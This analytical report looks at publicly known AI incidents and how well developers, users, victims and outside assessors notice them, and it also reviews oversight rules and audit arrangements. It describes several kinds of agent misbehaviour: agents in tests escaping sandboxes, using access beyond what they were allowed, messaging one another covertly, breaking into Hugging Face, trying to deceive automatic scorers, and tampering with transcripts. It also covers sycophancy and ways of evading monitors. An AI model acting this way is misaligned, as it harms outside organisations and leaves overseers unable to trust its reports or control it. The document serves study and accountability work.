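Without such a register, the nearest substitute is publicly known AI incidents. Few of them involved a developer removing a monitor, but we can often work out what the developer believed beforehand, who first noticed the problem, and how long that took. This helps us judge whether developers would notice if their own predictions were wrong.

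| Incident | Setting | What the developer believed | Start | Who noticed first, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes too flattering | Public product | Tests and a small user trial looked good | 25 April 2025 | Users, by complaining, and OpenAI staff watching early use | About 2 days |
| Three faults make Claude's answers worse | Public product | Benchmarks and small trial releases would reveal a decline | 5 August 2025 | Users, by complaining | About 3 weeks until Anthropic investigated |
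| Claude models breach three organisations | Testing | The tests did not touch real systems | From April 2026 | Anthropic, in a later review | Up to 3 months |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | Testing (alleged) | Tests ran under strict controls (alleged) | June 2026 | Unclear | About 2 months |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal software service | Testing | The agents were isolated | 26 June 2026 | OpenAI's security monitoring | 1 day, but the test continued |
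| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Testing | The agents were isolated | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face's security monitoring | About 2 days (9 for OpenAI) |
| OpenAI agents spread through OpenAI's own systems | Testing | The agents were isolated | 19 July 2026 | OpenAI's security monitoring | Same day |
| An OpenAI agent gets past internet restrictions | Training | The agent could not reach outside services | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI, by its own account | 5 days at most |

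Only the two cases from 2025 happened in products the public was using. The others began in testing or training, where developers often switch off safeguards that customers' versions have. Those cases are therefore weak evidence of how often released agents misbehave, but better evidence of how well developers notice what their systems are doing.

### Two faults that users noticed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated tests looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. It had no release test for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

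Over the weekend, users complained that ChatGPT was praising almost anything they wrote. By Sunday, their feedback and OpenAI's own data had persuaded the company to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI admitted that the model had skewed toward overly supportive responses, and Florida has since cited that admission in a lawsuit, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

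User feedback had also helped cause the fault. The update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give single answers, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. People may enjoy flattery in one answer and object only when they see it everywhere, so behavior that earns good ratings can still lead to complaints.

The Claude case took longer to resolve. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. All three were in the systems that run Claude, not in what the model had learned.

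The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the mistake more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

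In late August, a faulty setting on some servers made Claude occasionally produce text that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer.

The remaining fault resembles the one in the Therac-20. In December 2024, Anthropic found that some servers sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. That fault then began to spoil answers, mainly from Claude Haiku 3.5.

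Anthropic normally tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to a small group first, but neither step revealed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores did not reflect the problems users saw. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had been complaining since early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. They seemed inconsistent because the faults had different symptoms on different platforms. Staff also did not immediately connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change.

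Some invented figures show why complaints are slow to reveal a rare fault. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of spoiled ones. When the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the complaint rate is

0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 10% = 1.07%

Such a small rise could easily be chance. When the fault affects 16% of requests, the rate is 2.44%, more than double the normal level. Complaints can reveal that a service has become noticeably worse, but they are a poor way to find a failure that happens once in a million tasks, unless each failure does obvious damage.

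Anthropic responded by adding checks. It began developing more sensitive evaluations and running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI models exploit security flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop such work, because they would have hidden the models' full abilities. It relied instead on sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access. In its first statement about the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated". Whether the sandboxes would hold depended on how good the agents were at breaking into systems, which the test was meant to measure.

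The agents could all fetch software packages through the same internal service. Since May, agents in training had been using it to leave one another messages and, eventually, to reach the internet. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI lists several occasions when its staff or security tools detected part of this activity.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
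| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the messages and cases of forbidden internet access | As late as 6 July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the internal network, and staff traced this to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | The agents' heavy use had crashed the service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July |
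| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt service. They found Hugging Face users' exposed login details and, on Saturday 11 July, broke into the company's systems. By Monday they had run their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests, according to an account reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

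Hugging Face found the attack with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out real signs of trouble from routine security records. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes an autonomous AI attacker but doesn't identify the model or its owner.

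Hugging Face needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what had happened. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. These false alarms hindered a victim during an emergency, much as the display reset on Flight 903 hindered the pilots. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

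On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet suspect that its own agents might be responsible. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in, Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation, which had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

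Hugging Face deserves the credit for detecting the attack on it. OpenAI said in its July statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but according to the technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems that nobody had yet linked to Hugging Face. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before that alert.

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs three times before the break-in, but the company's monitoring prevented none of the harm. Part of the problem was that its monitors of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

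OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But it is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, and the outside investigation did not cover it. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because on 27 June staff investigated an alert, found the messages and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and this new rule could matter as much as the new monitor.

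Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to catch it. A monitor isn't technically independent if the agent can take control of it, even if the two share no data or code.

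Faulty test tasks seem to have prompted much of the behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Broken tasks distorted scores in the coding benchmarks that OpenAI audited, and in ExploitGym they also gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

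### What six days of outside investigation could establish

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack under an agreement with OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

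In July, OpenAI said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had already worked out how to produce the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The motive matters because a developer can protect answers from theft, but agents that try to deceive whatever grades them could also target any monitor that reads transcripts.

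The other difference is over tampering with the transcripts. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of tampering in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, about 7% of the total. In one, the agent appears to run a command to print one word and gets back another. All the examples they found were small tests, and they saw no sign that the agents meant to fool people as well as the scorer. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record. Someone needs to check whether they do, because offline monitoring depends on a record that the agent can't alter.

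OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The extra time made a large difference. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300. To check that the larger set was reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages.

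OpenAI chose the dates the investigators would examine and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. The investigators couldn't run the research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved, although OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

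They needed that access because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could check only some of it. They found errors and poor judgements that they had missed for some time, and the agents often failed to highlight the most important findings. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt later described the results as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

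GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. This is another example of the problem with using language models as judges. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because the investigators could check them against the raw records. Their conclusions about the agents' motives are less certain because they depend more on the AI summaries.

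Outside evaluators often work in a hurry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders in investigations like the one at OpenAI to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Searching the training data would have been especially useful at OpenAI, because the company's own review found that agents had learned some of this behaviour during training.

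### Breaches found by looking back

On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the earliest test was in April and that Anthropic had set the tests up incorrectly or let others do so. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

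If Anthropic's monitoring had identified the first breach when it happened, the company could have checked its other tests in April. The later review succeeded, which shows that records are worth keeping even if nobody reads them at the time, but it came only after an outside victim had shown what to look for. Hugging Face's monitoring was therefore valuable partly because it led other companies to find breaches in their own tests.

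ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that companies admitted after the attack on Hugging Face. In that incident, a Medicare portal was accessed in June 2026, which became public in August. A linked ITPro story attributes misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single outside testing company, Irregular. If that is right, the failures at the three developers had a common cause because all three had hired the same company. Hiring an outside tester doesn't make a test safer if every developer hires the same one and none of them checks its work.

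The clearest recent case of a developer catching a problem itself involved an OpenAI agent that got past internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work with its most capable models. OpenAI had reported the incident by 25 September. It responded much better than in June, when staff let the test continue. However, we have only OpenAI's account of how it noticed the problem, and the agent had already reached an outside service.

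### California's count of 80 incidents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. According to NPR, the state says OpenAI has acknowledged to state officials that agents escaped the company's control more than 80 times in tests. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the complaint describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing health information.

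The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested these allegations, and gives the alleged number as "at least 80". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. It also pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its notices to the organisations affected.

California calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The warnings between May and July give this claim some support, although their importance is easier to see now than it was then. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

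Even if OpenAI did give the state this number, we couldn't use it to work out how often OpenAI's agents escape control. One "loss of control" might mean a single agent visiting a forbidden website or 700 agents attacking a company. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the ExploitGym tests alone, and nobody has published the total across all its testing. The state also complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, so we don't know who noticed each one, or how soon.

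### How the public record misleads

NPR reports that the alleged number is higher than both what OpenAI has disclosed publicly and what outside researchers have found. If the number is right, most of these incidents are missing from the table, and the missing ones may differ from those that became public.

Publication bias exaggerates the role of outsiders. A company whose agents break into its own test systems has little reason to publish the incident if it notices within an hour, whereas a victim like Hugging Face may need to warn its customers. Suppose OpenAI had 80 incidents, noticed 72 of them first and published four of those, while outsiders noticed the other eight and published them all. Outsiders would have found two-thirds of the 12 publicly known incidents, but only 10% of all 80. OpenAI discovered on 5 July, for example, that agents had taken over an internal service, and we know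 about it only because OpenAI had to explain a later attack that it had missed.

Other biases make developers look better than they are. Incidents that no one notices go unreported. A victim without good monitoring may never discover a break-in, or may not realise that an AI agent was responsible. Even Hugging Face, which realised this almost at once, could not say whose agent it was. Developers also write most of the accounts. OpenAI's July statement claimed an internal discovery, and the table credits Anthropic with finding its three breaches, although an outsider's discovery came first and may well have prompted the search. Google confirmed a case involving its Gemini model in September 2026, but this did not establish who had noticed it, so the case can't count for either side.

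The mix of incidents is also not representative. Since July 2026, companies have searched their records for break-ins, so they have found more of them. A comparable search for agents that quietly changed a customer's settings might find just as many cases, or none.

We therefore can't use the table to estimate what share of errors outsiders find. It does show that confident developers with extensive monitoring have missed serious errors, or noticed them and failed to act, and that outsiders sometimes noticed first.

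### What users, victims and reviewers can notice

Users of the coding agent would quickly notice if it deleted a database or if its work became much worse. They would probably not notice a change to a security setting that had no visible effect. If the developer removed its monitor and relied on complaints, it would still learn about the obvious failures after the damage was done, but it could miss the changed setting for months.

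Affected third parties can notice failures that neither the developer nor its customers see. Hugging Face wasn't a customer in the test and had no access to OpenAI's forecasts or transcripts. It saw the effects on its own servers, so its monitoring worked regardless of why OpenAI's sandboxes had failed. This independence is very strong, but it helps only victims who can afford good monitoring, and only after an agent has reached them. They also need a way to find out whose agent it was. Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated separately for days before they made the connection by comparing stolen credentials.

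Wijk and colleagues, who were outside reviewers, arrived too late to prevent anything, but they corrected the explanation of the agents' motives and found altered transcripts. Companies that use other developers' models can also test them. According to The Vanguard USA, the AI company Cohere said in October 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. This is one company's claim about another's product, but anyone who can run the model can try to repeat the test.

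Reports from outsiders could also help to measure the coverage of a developer's own monitor, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose that in one year the coding agent's monitor finds 40 unauthorised changes and customers find ten, and that five are on both lists. The monitor found half of the changes that customers found. If those ten are a fair sample, it found about half of all changes, so the total is about

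40 × 10 / 5 = 80

The two lists contain 45 different changes, which suggests that nobody noticed the other 35. This estimate comes from the agent's real failures, unlike a test with planted attacks. It will be too low if customers and the monitor both tend to notice the obvious changes, as seems likely. The developer also has to finalize its own list before customers' reports arrive. Otherwise it could add the customers' discoveries to its list and appear to have found everything.

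## Rules and contracts: when outside checks may be reduced and who controls them

Comparing the monitor's list of unauthorised changes with the customers' list works only if the developer shares its own list, and it may prefer not to. What outsiders can see therefore depends on laws, technical standards and contracts. Some of these also determine whether a developer with a good internal record can be excused from outside checks. Bank supervisors, for instance, require less capital when a bank's risk model predicts well, but they still compare the model's predictions with the bank's losses.

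### The European exemption for similar models

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which might cause very large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers that sign the chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests.

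A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It is also exempt if it searched for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none.

The reference model can be one that has been through the Code's full risk assessment with acceptable results, or one that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must know it well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

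- The developer has no reason to expect that it could cause harm in materially different ways.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from increases too small to add any real risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

The developer makes this judgement itself and reports it to the European Commission's AI Office. The Office can challenge it, but mostly with evidence the developer collected. In effect, the developer uses its internal capability model to decide whether anyone else needs to test the new model.

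The evidence can be weak. Newer models tend to gain more from extra computing power, so a newer model can score the same as an older one on a lightweight test even when it is more capable. Such a test is also very unlikely to reveal failures as rare as the coding agent's unauthorised changes. The condition about known differences is also weak, because a developer that looks less hard will know of fewer differences.

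In practice, the exemption mostly applies to smaller models and minor revisions, because a new flagship model nearly always scores higher than the last one and so doesn't qualify. Sending every smaller model and minor revision to outside evaluators would use up time that they could spend on more dangerous models. Even a developer whose predictions had always been right would need outside evaluators for a more capable model.

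After release, every signatory must keep monitoring its model through, for example, user feedback, incident report forms and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. But the exemption for similar models also removes the duty to provide this access. If a developer wrongly decides that its new model is similar to the old one, it loses both the outside check before release and the later one that might have revealed the mistake. It would be safer for the exemption to cover only the tests before release.

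Developers that don't qualify for an exemption still have a lot of freedom. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. They add that evaluators often get limited model access, information and time.

### A cap on credit and a date in the calendar

Chemical plants and refineries have a stricter rule. IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries, separates the ordinary control system, which keeps temperatures and pressures where operators want them, from the safety system, which shuts the process down in an emergency. The control system also prevents some accidents, for example by opening a valve when the pressure rises. But unless engineers build it to the standard's requirements for safety systems, they can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from it. They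 also can't assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Both limits apply however long the plant has run without trouble.

The coding agent's developer could face a similar cap. Suppose the agent would attempt 10,000 unauthorised changes a year, but it reviews its own commands before running them, and the developer calculates that this review stops 999 in every 1,000, leaving the predicted ten a year. If the developer could claim at most a tenfold reduction, it would get credit for stopping only 9,000 and would have to plan for the other 1,000. The monitor would then appear to save $16 million a year, so it would stay in place.

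If the developer's calculation is right, the cap is expensive, because the monitor saves only $160,000 a year and costs $800,000. Under IEC 61511, however, engineers can earn more credit for a control system by building it to the safety standard, which means opening its design to scrutiny rather than waiting for a longer record. Plants must also periodically review how often they test the safety system, taking past test results into account. A good record can therefore lead to fewer tests, but it isn't enough to justify removing the system.

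Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Because the audits are due however well the previous year went, nobody has to decide whether a model is safe enough to skip one. But if the coding agent's developer releases a new version every two weeks, 26 versions will come out between audits.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

The most detailed terms for outside access to AI developers are in contracts that the developers negotiated themselves. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says it pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to ITPro, OpenAI says it agreed to independent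 assessments of its safety controls. Neither description includes a right for evaluators to see particular records or publish their findings, so those terms depended on negotiation.

The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reports that both companies, fearing for their trade secrets, sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

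Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. The company is setting up three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level, which also includes access like an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR's team received company computers and office space, and that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

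OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with Anthropic's because Apollo also has a team of six.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
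| Access | Internal tools, on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and training checkpoints, with relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, except on the topics above | OpenAI selects the staff |
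| Redaction | Only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Answering a redaction | METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions |

The terms on redaction are fairly similar. Neither developer can suppress a conclusion just because it is embarrassing, and both assessors can tell readers that something is missing. The terms on access and interviews differ much more. METR starts with everything that Anthropic's risk assessors see except a short list of items, whereas Apollo starts with a selection made by OpenAI.

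Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. But an employee's account matters most when no document supports it, and in that case OpenAI decides whether readers learn what the employee said.

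OpenAI's terms with its other assessors vary. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within the access it has. Mother Jones reports that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it than from the other three assessors about whether to trust OpenAI's claims.

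The engagements are also short, at four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. METR has worked with Anthropic for longer, having reviewed the company's risk reports for about a year before it got the new access.

### Assessing a developer is not monitoring its product

OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo, for example, will examine four claims: that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, that models don't do so under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. All four could be part of a safety case, but none concerns what released agents are doing to customers' code and data.

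The agreements therefore can't replace the coding agent's monitor, because the agent will still be doing 27,000 tasks a day after an assessor leaves at the end of four months.

METR's other planned project at OpenAI, an assessment of the company's monitors, comes closest to a check on monitoring itself. The two have agreed to it only preliminarily. It would follow a pilot in the summer of 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. A developer that wants to remove a monitor because a stronger one has replaced it would need this kind of evidence, and the evidence would have to be recent, since coverage can change whenever the developer changes the agent or the monitor.

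### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and all have very narrow access. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

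Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI acknowledged, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had argued that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they can use an established process to obtain statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, says the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

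The critics are right that being able to talk only to approved colleagues, without reading their messages, falls short of the promised ordinary employee access. Mowshowitz agrees, although he is glad that the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI plausibly met its weaker commitment under the White House Accord. The access may still be enough for some narrower questions. For example, to test whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, Apollo needs the model, the monitor and computing power more than it needs access to Slack.

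Restricting conversations with staff does more harm when assessors are looking for what the company has overlooked. For example, one OpenAI team had noticed the agents' messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Outside assessors would be most likely to learn of something like this by talking freely to staff or reading what they write to one another. If OpenAI chooses whom assessors meet, it will tend to choose people who work on problems it already knows about, even if it has nothing to hide.

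The new terms are still better for outsiders than those of the summer pilot. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Apollo can now at least explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

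### When auditors don't depend on the companies they audit

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who assesses them. The best evidence on whether that matters is a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there already had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results risked losing the client.

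The trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, picked at random, the researchers changed the rules:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other people to repeat a random sample of the measurements, and told auditors that this would happen.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

The researchers also repeated some of the measurements at the remaining plants, which kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false reports put a plant's pollution just below the limit.

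Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking past about 8% of the others. Honest reports don't reduce pollution by themselves, so plants must have expected the regulator to act on them.

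The trial is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can mislead the public on a large scale, and that different incentives can largely fix this. But the researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. A developer that copied only one of these might get much less benefit.

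Measurement is also one of three important differences between Gujarat's factories and AI companies. Anyone with the right equipment can sample the same chimney and get a comparable reading. But METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours for the same attempts, depending on how METR counted cheating. If two AI assessors disagree, the reason may be an honest difference in method, which makes dishonest reports harder to spot.

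The audits in Gujarat also had legal force. Plants had to accept them, and the regulator could punish plants for polluting. An AI developer that lets assessors in voluntarily can refuse one it didn't choose.

Third, Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors doing much the same job, whereas there are few leading AI developers and their assessors specialise. Random assignment might give assessors work outside their field, such as sending biologists to study a model's internal workings.

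Central payment and repeat checks would be easier to adopt. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay assessors. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Assessors who work with a single company would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

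Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn about less obvious ties. Some assessors used to work for AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell, and others may hope for a job at the company they are assessing. A central fund wouldn't remove those ties, so it would also need rules on conflicts of interest. As long as contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes an assessment could stop paying.

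The assessors working in autumn 2026 differ in how exposed they are to pressure from the companies they assess. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can probably afford to refuse bad terms, provided that the money doesn't come from those companies. Goodfire is a business, and Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a sale that large would make it harder for any assessor to stay impartial.

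### Secrets, privacy and too few assessors

Developers have real reasons to limit outside access. Reuters reports that they worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, but that the information they most want to protect may also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a company's training methods are a valuable secret, but they may also explain why its model cheats.

Security is a related problem. Anthropic points out that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. A report describing exactly how to evade a monitor would help attackers, and possibly agents, until the developer fixed the weakness. Attackers can also target assessors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

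These worries justify controls on where information goes more than on what an assessor examines or concludes. In the summer pilot, OpenAI accompanied the two researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. These measures make it harder to carry secrets to a rival and don't weaken the findings. A short delay before publication gives a developer time to fix a weakness. Neither concern is a reason to stop an assessor from speaking privately to an employee inside the building.

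Privacy is a stronger objection for deployed systems. The coding agent's transcripts contain its customers' code, passwords and business plans, and those customers never agreed to let METR read them. Anthropic withholds all customer data from METR. This is reasonable, but it means METR can't directly check how often Claude makes unauthorised changes in customers' systems, which someone deciding whether to remove a monitor needs to know.

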